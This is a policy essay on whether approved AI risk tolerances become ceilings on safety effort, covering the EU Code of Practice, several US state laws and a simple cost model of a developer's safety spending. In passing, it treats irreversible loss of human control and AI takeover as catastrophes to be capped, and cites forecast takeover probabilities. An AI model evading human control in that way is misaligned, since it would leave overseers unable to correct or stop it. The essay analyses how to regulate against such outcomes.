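# Approved AI Risk Tolerances as Ceilings on Safety Effort

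## What an approved risk tolerance is and how it could become a ceiling

A risk tolerance is the highest level of risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm, that a decision-maker will accept. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* (Behrens and Özcan) describes how government agencies define acceptable risk for nuclear plants, food, medicines and aircraft, and leave companies to prove that they meet it. Since about 2023, governments and researchers have discussed similar limits for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which a handful of companies build. These would cover catastrophes, such as mass deaths from a weapon that an AI system helped make, or an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

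An approved risk tolerance is one that a government has set, ratified or formally accepted. Critics worry that these tolerances limit safety efforts as well as risk, because a company that has reached the accepted level may see no reason to keep spending on safety. The ceiling effect occurs when the approval itself causes risk to stop falling or to fall more slowly.

A likelihood means little unless the harm and the time period are specified. Behrens and Özcan report that operators of US reactors must show that the chance of damage to the reactor core is below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. The UK nuclear regulator also uses one in 10,000 a year, but for the death of a person outside the site, which is a much rarer consequence of an accident than core damage. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates that an AI hazard of 1 percent a month adds up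 to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

### Limits, goals and the duty to go further

A limit is a level of risk or exposure that no firm may lawfully exceed. The usual example is from aviation. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a workshop summary by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, the US Federal Aviation Administration caps the probability of "failure conditions that would prevent continued safe flight and landing" at one in a billion per flight-hour. A design that exceeds this probability should not carry passengers.

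A goal guides a regulator's decisions but does not bind each firm. UK nuclear safety has something close to both a limit and a goal for the yearly chance that an accident kills a given person off the site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects new facilities to keep that chance at or below one in 10,000, though this number rests more on the regulator's own policy than on statute. It treats one in a million as a benchmark below which its inspectors generally need not press for further safety improvements.

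The operator's own duty to reduce risk does not end at either figure. UK law requires it to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even below the limit. Radiation protection has the same duty, called ALARA, "as low as reasonably achievable". Aven's *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles* describes it as a reversed burden of proof, in which the firm must adopt every risk-reducing measure it has identified unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the gain. Where such a duty works, reaching the limit determines only whether the firm may operate.

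### Risk tolerances and capability thresholds

AI companies mostly publish capability thresholds instead of risk tolerances. A capability threshold is a model ability that triggers extra safety measures, and it is used in place of a direct risk estimate. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* that a risk threshold, their term for a tolerance, concerns the probability and severity of harm, while a capability threshold concerns what the model can do and which safeguards would be adequate. For example, "Less than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe a month" is a tolerance, and "If the model can give a novice real help with a biological weapon, add these safeguards before release" is a capability threshold. Evaluators can test for the ability today, but nobody has a dependable way to measure the probability.

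Every capability threshold still depends on some view of how much risk is too much, and companies rarely state that view. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' published safety policies, and every provider scored below 25 percent on defining risk tolerances. The policies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" where they should have given measurable conditions.

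Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, who work on AI governance, recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions as long as estimates of AI risk remain unreliable. But they think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set the risk thresholds. The case for an outside number is that it can bring business conduct into line with society's concerns and that it guards against motivated reasoning when a company judges its own risk. Participants at the workshop gave the related reason that "how safe is safe enough" is a value judgement, which a precise probability can hide.

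In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, which 166 experts answered in the autumn of 2024, participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also warned that companies may underestimate their risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. This agreement should be discounted somewhat because the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds are appropriate and, as Schuett and colleagues acknowledge, may have implied that they are.

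As of late 2026, no state appears to have approved a numerical limit on the probability of AI catastrophe. The closest thing to one is a proposal published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the US government could hold each company below 1 percent existential risk per month, as estimated by third-party assessors. Gan's paper, dated November 2026, still treats such a cap as a proposal. Neither work surveys national law, so the finding that no state has approved a limit is provisional.

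The AI Futures Project's worked example assumes a 75 percent chance of AI takeover if development runs at full speed, and about 40 percent if the US slows down as much as it can while staying ahead of China. Spread over three companies and eighteen months, the 40 percent comes to roughly 1 percent a month for each company. (That rate gives a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or a probability of about 42 percent.) The group calls this threshold "enormously high" compared with the aviation figure. The threshold reflects what one country might manage under competition, and the group proposes to adjust it as evidence comes in. A government that approved the number and never revised it would fix in place a level that nobody thinks is good.

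### The ceiling argument

Written out as premises, the argument runs:

1. Reducing risk costs a developer money, computing power, time or product performance.
2. Developers keep paying that cost mainly because outsiders press them to: regulators, courts, customers, the public.
3. When a government approves a level of risk as acceptable, the pressure falls away for any developer at or below that level.
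4. Investment in further risk reduction therefore ends at the approved level.

Safety work uses resources that could go elsewhere. In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research into stronger models, and safety research, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. One policy that meets both a risk cap and a deadline reduces the value customers get from five years of service by 13 percent. That figure comes from a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than on measurement, but the trade-off would run in the same direction if the figure were different.

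The claim about outside pressure has a standard economic basis. Ersdal, in *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria?*, a presentation for Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority, notes that society will often put more weight on safety than companies do, because society often loses more from an accident than the company does. A company left alone would still have some reason to keep spending on safety, since an accident could bring it direct losses, liability and damage to its reputation. The argument therefore holds only if those reasons are weak once risk is below the approved tolerance.

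The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Approval by a regulator is certain to remove one source of pressure only if the law requires no further risk reduction below the approved tolerance. The premise also assumes that approval reduces pressure from courts, insurers and customers, but whether it does is an empirical question.

The fullest statements of the argument come from outside AI. Aven, a risk researcher at the University of Stavanger, says one of the "myths" of his field is that risk acceptance criteria (upper limits on acceptable risk) contribute to a high standard of safety. He imagines a government choosing between a weak limit on the yearly probability of a serious oil spill, one in 1,000, and a strong one, one in 10,000. He argues that it will choose the weak limit, because the strong one could rule out a project whose benefits justify the extra risk. An oil company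 writing its own criterion will do the same. Nearly everyone then meets the limit, risk analysis becomes a check whose result is known beforehand, and people focus on meeting a minimum standard "instead of continuous improvement and risk reduction".

Ersdal reaches much the same conclusion from the regulator's side. Quantitative criteria "generally do not stimulate risk reduction", and many analyses in the Norwegian industry compare an installation with criteria that it clearly meets. He adds that criteria could do harm, because when resources are limited, money spent on satisfying them may come out of other safety investments. The presentation draws on work by two consultancies, Proactima and Preventor. Havtil's *Use of risk acceptance criteria* (Havtil is the authority's present name) describes Proactima's report as a feasibility study that reviews current practice and research. All of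 this is informed judgement from people who know the industry, with no before-and-after measurement of safety effort. Norwegian operators may also define their own criteria, so the complaint is not strictly about levels that a state has approved. If it is right, a criterion can stall improvement even when no government has approved it.

Critics of acceptance criteria tend to propose reducing risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), or something similar. Aven and Vinnem (2005) propose a regime for offshore oil and gas that has no pre-defined acceptance limits and bases each decision on cost-effectiveness, broadly defined. Ersdal is less hopeful about ALARP because it depends on somebody wanting to find good measures, and he notes that in practice firms often fall back on cost-benefit calculations.

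This argument appears only in passing in writing about AI. The AI Futures Project comes closest when it lists the limitations of its own proposal and writes that a cap on assessed risk "may not adequately incentivize long-run safety research". Its reason, different from the one above, is that monthly assessments reward whatever lowers risk in the near term and miss research whose benefits come years later. It also warns that companies will press assessors to find their systems safe. Elsewhere the proposal implies that a cap can encourage safety effort, since a company would gain by adopting safer but less efficient methods that lower its assessed risk.

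### Three versions and what would test them

The argument as usually put runs together three claims that can be true or false separately.

One possibility is that developers stop at the approved limit. A developer whose risk is above the limit would invest in safety until it got there and no further. The evidence for this would be bunching, where reported risk estimates cluster just inside the limit and safety spending levels off once a developer reaches it. If developers kept reducing their risk well below the limit when nothing else compelled them to, that would be evidence against it. Bunching alone proves little, because developers may have understated their risk to pass, or may have run out of cheap safety measures near the limit and would have stopped there anyway. A better test would compare these developers with similar ones that face no approved limit, or compare the same developer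 before and after the approval.

AI complicates this because the risk grows as models become more capable. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap without new safety knowledge. Bringing it down to the cap takes nearly six halvings, or at least 17.2 months with all computing power in safety research. Under the rule that Gan models, a developer that hits the cap slows down just enough to stay there and moves the freed computing power into safety, so safety work continues even though risk has stopped falling. Gan assumes this behavior and does not forecast that companies would follow it. If they did, a flat risk estimate would not by itself show that safety work had stalled, so an observer would also have to track how much effort goes into safety.

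Another version of the claim is that firms already safer than the limit requires will let their risk rise towards it. Performing better than the legal limit requires is called over-compliance, and the gap between a firm's risk and the limit is its safety margin. Margin spending is using up some of that gap to cut costs or improve performance while staying legal. The claim would be supported if developers with a comfortable margin at the date of approval then moved towards the limit, and if their risk rose faster than that of developers without one. It would be refuted if margins held or widened even when developers could make money by spending them. If Aven is right that approved limits tend to be weak, this version matters more than the first, because few firms would ever start above the limit and have to reduce their risk to reach it.

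The AI Futures Project's design would even encourage companies to use some of their margin. It calls for them to advance capabilities when they have a strong case that doing so is safe, on the view that time with more capable AI helps safety research. Risk can also drift upward without an approved number. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines companies that judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline such as models already available. Under this practice, small increases can accumulate and erode safety standards. If risk rose after an approval, anyone attributing the rise to the approval would therefore need to check whether competitors' releases at the time could explain it.

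The remaining claim is that the regulator may lose its grounds for asking for more, whether developers are greedy or conscientious. A regulator identifies a safety measure that a developer could afford, the developer answers that its risk is already at the accepted level, and the regulator gives way or loses in court. Records of such refusals would support this claim, as would a regulator that stopped proposing measures to reduce risk below the accepted level after approving it. A regulator that tightened the level, or ordered a measure to reduce risk below it and won, would be evidence against the claim. The legal text matters a great deal, because a regulator that can invoke a duty like ALARP can answer the developer's objection. Even so, practice may not change much. Ersdal expects that Norwegian operators would probably go on using acceptance criteria as they do now, whichever regime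 the authorities chose.

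## What current AI rules ask of developers below the accepted level

Several governments now require frontier developers to decide how much risk they accept and to act on that decision. If Aven and Ersdal are right, a level that a company sets for itself can also stall safety work. Whether current AI rules encourage this depends on their wording: who chooses the accepted level, whether it is a number, what a developer must still do after meeting it, and who can tighten it.

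### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places safety duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Companies may meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign and has to show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

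The Code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lets each developer set its own accepted level of risk. Each signatory writes a framework that contains "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and explains why meeting them makes the risk acceptable. The criteria must take the form of tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each tier is a capability threshold, to which the company may add risk estimates. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the company's present model has reached.

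A company also has to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it can use a word such as "moderate" or "critical", so it can declare its risk acceptable without giving a number. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the full framework within five business days of the company's final sign-off. The chapter does not require the Office to approve the criteria, so they are not an approved tolerance.

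The duty to add safeguards ends once the risk counts as acceptable. Before release, a company identifies and analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process until they are, and then it may proceed. A separate commitment covers safeguards over the model's whole life, but its stated purpose is also to keep the risk acceptable. The chapter contains nothing like the British duty to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

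A signatory must stay below its own risk limit by a "safety margin" wide enough to cover errors in testing, improvements to the model after the test, and safeguards that users get around. Suppose a model falls slightly short of the tier for helping a novice make a biological weapon. The company must consider whether its testers drew out everything the model can do and, if there is serious doubt, treat the tier as reached. It must also act early if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. The margin in effect lowers the limit, but it does not require the company to reduce risk below that lower limit. A company that learns to measure its risk better could justify a thinner margin, and might then lawfully release a more capable model with the same safeguards.

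The "state of the art" standard comes closer to imposing a continuing duty. The chapter's glossary defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Signatories promise to keep their frameworks at least at that standard, and to meet it when they test models, estimate risk and check whether safeguards work. They promise that the safeguards themselves will be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. A recital, one of the introductory clauses that guide interpretation, adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule the risk out.

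A regulator could argue that this creates a duty of steady improvement. The framework describes the company's safeguards and must stay at the forefront, so the safeguards must keep pace with the best available. The developer would reply that a safeguard is "necessary" only if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. The developer's reading fits the commitments better, because the commitments name acceptable risk as the purpose of the safeguards. The recital helps the regulator, because few developers could conclusively rule out a danger such as loss of control. Even if the regulator won, the standard would depend on the field, rising when a laboratory or an outside researcher found something better. If the leading companies all stopped at their own accepted levels, the standard would rise only as fast as outsiders raised it.

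When a developer's risk is below the accepted level, the firm requirement is to keep reassessing it. At least every 12 months after release, the developer must review whether its framework is still adequate. It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as a model whose abilities have not changed. It must monitor the model in use, give independent evaluators access to it, and describe the safeguards it plans for its next models. A serious incident, a change in the model or a better method of testing can each undermine the earlier judgement and oblige the developer to update its case. The Code can therefore require more safety work from a developer that was content with its risk, but mainly by revealing that the risk is higher than the developer thought.

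The developer can tighten its criteria at any time. It can also loosen them, as long as it records how and why in a changelog and can still justify the result. The Commission can revise the Code, but the chapter has no timetable for its own revision. In an accompanying statement, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to set one, with a review perhaps every two years and emergency updates in very rare cases.

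Since August 2026 the Commission has also had the power to enforce the Act's duties on these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among its enforcement powers. The Commission can use these powers to dispute a company's claim that its risk is acceptable, but they are too new to have much of a record.

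### California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its stricter duties apply to developers that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, secures its models and works with third parties. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes one of the act's requirements as greater transparency in defining and assessing catastrophic risk thresholds. The developer therefore picks its own threshold and must explain it.

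A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen quote, also covers failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, and failing to report an incident, but not accepting too much risk. A developer can therefore be fined for falling short of an ambitious framework but not for meeting a weak one.

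The developer still has duties after it has met its framework. It must update the document every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), and it normally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The act also protects risk staff who report a "specific and substantial" danger to the state Attorney General, even if the danger is below the accepted level and the company has kept every promise in its framework. But the quoted penalty clause sets no fine for the danger itself, and none of these duties requires the developer to reduce its risk.

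A second California law, SB 813, came much closer to setting an official accepted level of risk, but legislators removed the provision. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) contains the successive versions. In a 2025 version, the Attorney General would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models, and each body would have needed a plan ensuring "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified. A developer sued over harm from a certified model would have started with a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. If the state had approved such a plan, it would have indirectly accepted whatever level of risk the plan allowed.

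The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes the different design the bill had by June 2026. A state commission would have written two kinds of standard and reviewed both at least once a year. A "minimum compliance standard" would have tested whether a system met California law. An "advanced safety standard" would have tested, among other things, whether a system substantially exceeded the minimum and whether its developer had reached and kept a level of risk that was "appropriate" to its uses and to the severity and likelihood of harm. This version would not have required developers to aim for the higher standard, but it would have given those that passed the minimum a higher official grade to aim for.

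The governor signed a much reduced version of the bill in September 2026. Under the enacted wording in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to write criteria for designating expert auditors, called independent verification organizations. Applicants propose their own metrics and methods. The agency must review its criteria regularly, but they cover the auditors' competence and independence, not the risk of the models. SB 813 therefore sets no accepted level of risk, and because no developer has to hire an auditor, it requires nothing of developers above or below such a level. An auditor's chosen method could still reflect a private judgement of how much risk is too much.

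### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days, and their frameworks must contain more detail. The added detail may give the public a better view of the level a developer has accepted, but the developer, not the state, still chooses that level.

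Illinois approved an AI law, SB 315, by mid-2026. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies), groups it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE as light-touch regulation. But Illinois requires third-party evaluation, whereas California and New York only require developers to disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator. An outside evaluator makes it harder for a company to understate its risk to stay within its own criteria. It does less about a company that measures its risk honestly and decides the result is good enough.

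The state laws set the severity part of a risk tolerance but not the likelihood. CSIS reports that all the current state bills define catastrophe by its size, with thresholds of more than 50 to 100 deaths and more than $1 billion in damage. The bills require developers to publish a safety framework, assess risks and plan safeguards, and CSIS describes the developer as the one who determines "whether and when" to apply a safeguard. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully, which CSIS discusses as a response to models that exceed certain risk thresholds. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains this requirement.

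### Federal measures

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by June 2026, when CSIS's comparison ends. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the federal government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements to evaluate unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS mentions no pass mark in these arrangements. The government can intervene without one, as it did on 12 June, when it used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models.

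The White House Accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported its signing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). Its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which are ways of checking a company's behavior that the company could adopt at any level of risk. The government cannot use a voluntary agreement to hold a company to a stricter level of risk than the company accepts.

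Some in the industry want AI rules to include a pass mark. The California committee's analysis quotes a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who would model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration. Frontier models would have to pass technical testing and auditing, and regulators would block or reverse the release of any that did not meet high safety standards. Someone would have to decide what meets those standards. If a government did so and attached no further duty, a developer that passed would have official acceptance of its risk, which no developer gets under current rules.

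The table sets out the answers for each instrument.

| Instrument | Who chooses the accepted level | Is it a number? | What a developer owes below it | Who can tighten it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Developer, with a written justification | Optional | Regular reassessment, monitoring, outside evaluation, a state-of-the-art framework | Developer; Commission, by enforcing the Act or revising the Code |
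| SB 53 (California) | Developer | Not required | Keep to its framework, update it yearly, report incidents and internal-use risks | Developer; legislature |
| RAISE (New York) | Developer | Not required | Much as SB 53, with faster incident reports | Developer; legislature |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Developer | Not required | Much as SB 53, plus third-party evaluation | Developer; legislature |
| SB 813 (California) | Nobody | No | Nothing; audits are optional | Legislature; the agency sets criteria for auditors only |
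| White House Accord | Nobody | No | Voluntary controls, external auditor, board committee | Signatories, by agreement |

### Where a ceiling could form

Developers are more likely to stop adding safeguards at the accepted level under the EU Code than under other current AI rules. A developer that has declared its risk acceptable has no clear duty to add more until a new test, an incident or a stronger model prompts a reassessment. How long the pause lasts would depend on how fast models improve. If each new model reaches the next tier, the developer has to add safeguards each time, and any pause is short. If models stay in the same tier for years on one danger, such as harmful manipulation, safeguards against it could stay unchanged for just as long. The pause would result from the developer's own criterion, which the Commission would at most have left in place, so it would be weak evidence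 of what happens when a government approves the level.

SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 give developers less of a stopping point for safety work. A developer could stop once it had met the commitments in its framework, but it wrote those commitments itself and can reduce them next year. The law would then have failed to push the developer to do more, which is a different fault from discouraging it from doing more.

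The Code's comparison rules make drift towards an accepted level possible. A developer may class a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, which exempts the new model from compulsory outside evaluation and some reporting duties. The comparison disregards minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The Code limits the build-up of small increases that worried GovAI, because a reference model must have gone through the full assessment itself or have been on the market before the Code appeared. On the natural reading, a company cannot use each slightly riskier model as the reference for the next. The limit is weakest for older models, which a company can use as references without ever having put them through the full process, as long as it has no reasonable grounds to think their risk unacceptable.

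The Code's security duties can also shrink without any change in the developer's own criteria. They do not apply to a model that is less capable than some model whose parameters anyone can download. Thieves gain little from stealing such a model, so the exemption makes sense for each model on its own. But the capability level above which companies must protect their models rises every time someone releases a stronger open model.

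The worry that approving a risk level leaves a regulator without grounds to ask for more applies least to the EU. A company could tell the AI Office that its risk meets the criteria it submitted months ago, to which the Office did not object. The Office could answer that it never approved them, that the justification no longer holds, or that the safety margin is too small given the uncertainty. California is in a weaker position under SB 53. If the state wanted a developer to adopt an affordable safeguard that its framework left out, the developer could reply that it had complied with the framework, and the state would have no answer under the penalty clause. The state lacks grounds to ask for more because legislators never provided them, not because it approved a risk level.

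California has not set an accepted level of risk, but if it did, wording in SB 813 would protect the regulator. The agency must state prominently that publishing its criteria is not an endorsement of any AI system. In a lawsuit over harm, an auditor's examination of a system under one of the law's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. A developer therefore could not use a clean audit to claim that the state had accepted its risk.

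## What a developer gains by going below the approved level

If the law doesn't require a developer to reduce risk below an approved level, the developer will do so only if the extra safety is worth more to it than it costs. A small model illustrates this comparison with made-up figures, since nobody has measured the real ones for an AI company.

### One firm and one limit

Suppose a developer chooses the yearly probability of catastrophe, p, by deciding how much to spend on safety. Reaching p costs it k·ln(1/p) a year, where ln is the natural logarithm and k sets the price of safety. Under this formula every halving of risk costs the same, about 0.69 times k, whether the developer goes from 10 percent to 5 or from 0.1 percent to 0.05. L is the developer's own loss if the catastrophe happens. It counts only what would fall on the company, so it can be far smaller than the harm to everyone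 else. The developer picks p to minimize

k·ln(1/p) + L·p

A lower p raises the first term and shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives −k/p + L = 0, so the cheapest choice is p = k/L.

Let k be $50 million and L be $50 billion. Before any government approves a risk level, the developer chooses a risk of 0.1 percent a year. It spends about $345 million a year on safety and carries an expected loss of $50 million. It stops there because halving the risk again would cost $35 million and reduce the expected loss by only $25 million.

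Now suppose a government approves a risk of 0.01 percent a year and enforces it perfectly. The developer spends another $115 million a year, cuts its risk tenfold and stops again, because a further halving would still cost $35 million and would save only $2.5 million. As the critics predict, the company stays at the approved level with no interest in going further, but without the approval it would have stopped at ten times the risk.

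An approved level of 1 percent, by contrast, does not bind, because the developer is already at 0.1 percent and stays there if nothing else changes. But the approval could reduce L. A court might treat an approved risk as evidence of reasonable care, or customers might stop asking questions. If L falls by half, to $25 billion, the preferred risk doubles to 0.2 percent. The table works through these cases and a few others.

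| Approved level | L after approval | Risk the developer chooses | Compared with no approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 billion | 0.1% | |
| 0.01% | $50 billion | 0.01% | Ten times lower |
| 0.01% | $25 billion | 0.01% | Ten times lower |
| 0.15% | $25 billion | 0.15% | Half as high again |
| 1% | $50 billion | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| 1% | $25 billion | 0.2% | Twice as high |
| 1% | $2.5 billion | 1% | Ten times higher |

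In this model, a line below 0.1 percent reduces risk whatever happens to L. A line above 0.1 percent cannot reduce risk, and it raises risk if the approval lowers L. The effect of an approval therefore depends on where developers would have been without it. If Aven is right that governments tend to choose weak limits, the lower rows matter most. The table also shows why bunching is hard to interpret. The developers facing 0.01 percent and 0.15 percent both end up exactly on the line, but the second gets there by letting its risk rise.

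The size of the effect depends on the cost formula. Suppose each halving of risk costs twice as much as the one before, so the cost of safety is c/p for some constant c. The best choice is then p = √(c/L), and cutting L by half still raises risk, but by 41 percent instead of 100 percent.

The formula also assumes that catastrophe is certain if the developer spends nothing. With a lower starting risk, r, the cost becomes k·ln(r/p), but the developer still chooses a risk of k/L. When a stronger model doubles the starting risk, the developer pays another $35 million a year to keep its risk at that level. Its effort rises while its risk stays flat, much as in Gan's scenario.

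### Whether approval reduces the developer's own loss

The closest published model to this one is in Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, where firms spend money on "care" that makes accidents less likely. A firm that causes harm pays for it only if someone sues, and then only up to the value of its assets. Its expected payment after an accident, the counterpart of L, is therefore the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets.

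Under liability alone, firms take too little care whenever lawsuits are uncertain or their assets are too small to pay for the harm. When a regulator also requires a minimum level of care, each firm takes either that level or the level liability would have induced, whichever is greater. Some firms exceed the standard because they have a lot to lose. But if lawsuits are rare enough, or assets small enough relative to the harm, no firm does more than the regulator requires.

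The standard never lowers care in Shavell's model, because he assumes that a firm that meets it remains just as liable as before. If the ceiling argument is right, that assumption is false. His advice to regulators depends on the same assumption. He finds that when liability works reasonably well, the best standard is looser than it would be under regulation alone, because liability leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the standard requires. If a government approved a loose tolerance for this reason and the approval then weakened liability, the result would be worse than it planned.

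In Shavell's model, the regulator also cannot tell which firms could do the most harm, so it sets one standard suited to the average firm. The most dangerous firms ought to exceed that standard, but only liability gives them an incentive to do so.

According to the Mackinac Center's *The Use of Independent Standards*, judges have long been reluctant to clear a manufacturer of negligence just for following an outside standard, apparently because they fear that protected manufacturers would stop developing safer products. Compliance with a statute or regulation is not a defense either, though a 1978 Michigan law lets juries consider it. The example halves L to represent the effect of such evidence, which lowers L by some amount between nothing and everything.

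### Measurement error

So far the developer has known its risk exactly. Suppose instead that a government assessor estimates it, and that the estimate equals the true risk multiplied by a random factor whose logarithm follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation, σ, of 1 (a log-normal error). About two-thirds of estimates then fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the true risk. Present methods of estimating AI risk are probably less accurate than this.

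A developer that tolerates a 5 percent chance that its risk estimate will exceed the approved level has to aim well below that level. Five percent of a bell curve's area lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer divides the approved level by e^1.645, or about 5.2. If the approved level is 0.01 percent, it aims for roughly 0.002 percent, which costs another $82 million a year. If the penalty for a breach were severe enough that it would tolerate only a 1 percent chance, it would aim for about a tenth of the approved level.

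Such a developer over-complies fivefold to guard against the assessor's error, without valuing the extra safety, so its margin shrinks when the error does. If better testing cuts σ to 0.5, the divisor falls from 5.2 to 2.3. The developer can then let its true risk more than double and save $41 million a year, with the same 5 percent chance of a breach. A regulator that paid for the better testing would also have to lower the approved level to keep risk from rising.

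Noise also reduces drift under a weak limit. The developer whose L had halved wanted a risk of 0.2 percent under the 1 percent limit. With the fivefold margin, it stops at 0.19 percent and would stop there even if L fell much further.

All of this assumes that the developer cannot influence the error. A developer will press an assessor for a lower estimate if that is easier than lowering the risk, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to try.

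### Cheaper safety and the incentive to find it

Safety research lowers k. Without a limit, a fall in k from $50 million to $25 million would lead the developer to cut its risk from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. With the limit at 0.01 percent, the same fall saves it about $230 million a year and leaves its risk unchanged. The developer goes below the limit by choice only once k drops under $5 million, a tenth of the original $50 million. Until then, research only reduces what it spends. Its safety budget would shrink year after year, which could look like neglect, even though its risk stayed exactly at the approved level.

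Economists have studied this problem in pollution control. Paul Downing and Lawrence White in 1986, and Scott Milliman and Raymond Prince in 1989, compared a fixed emission standard with instruments that put a price on pollution. A cleaner technique makes the firm's existing emission cuts cheaper under either policy, but under a price the firm also saves money by cutting emissions further. Later work mostly agrees that pricing gives stronger incentives to innovate. *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments* (Requate, 2005) surveys the literature and concludes that in competitive markets, market-based instruments usually give better incentives to develop and adopt cleaner technology than direct regulation. *Technology Policy for Energy and the Environment*, by Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, likewise finds incentive-based policy more likely to foster cost-effective innovation.

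In the AI example, suppose the government replaced the limit with a charge of $4.5 billion a year for each percentage point of assessed risk. The developer's effective L would rise from $50 billion to $500 billion, and it would still choose a risk of 0.01 percent. Halving k would then be worth $238 million a year to it, against $230 million under the limit, so its incentive to look for cheaper methods would be almost the same. But it would use those methods to cut its risk to 0.005 percent under the charge, while under the limit its risk would stay at 0.01 percent.

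The gap is much wider for research that helps only below the approved level. Suppose a new method could cut risk from 0.01 percent to almost nothing but did not make 0.01 percent any easier to reach. Under the limit, the method is worth at most $5 million a year to the developer, its entire remaining expected loss. Under the charge, it could be worth up to $50 million. A fixed tolerance, even a strict one, therefore discourages the long-range research that would make much lower risk possible. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about its own proposal, though it attributes the problem to the monthly assessments.

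Companies underfund such work for other reasons too. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) explains that when a firm pays for new knowledge, it has trouble keeping others from using it, so competitors and customers get much of the benefit. The paper also describes a school of economists who doubt that firms calculate an optimum at all, and who think firms follow rules of thumb and settle for results that are good enough.

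If AI developers behave like that, the one-firm model could be wrong in either direction. A strict limit might push a complacent company to find a cheaper way to be safe. Jaffe and colleagues report that economists have generally been skeptical that regulation pays for itself in this way, and the evidence varies by industry. One study found that air pollution rules raised productivity in oil refining, while another found that pollution spending in pulp and paper mills crowded out productive investment almost entirely. Under a weak limit, a company that had never settled how safe to be could adopt the approved 1 percent as its rule of thumb, and its risk would rise to that level with no change in L.

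### Fear of a tighter rule

A developer may also avoid going lower because a regulator might notice. Suppose the line is again 1 percent, L is $50 billion, and a developer has chosen 0.1 percent for its own reasons. The developer expects the regulator to reset the line next year to whatever risk the regulator observes this year. Its next model will be twice as hard to make safe, which will raise k to $100 million and the developer's preferred risk to 0.2 percent.

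If the developer shows a risk of 0.1 percent now, it will have to hold that level next year, which will cost it $19 million more than its preferred level. If it lets its risk rise to 0.2 percent now, it loses $15 million this year but avoids the $19 million. The developer comes out ahead by running twice the risk it would otherwise choose, and the public bears the added risk.

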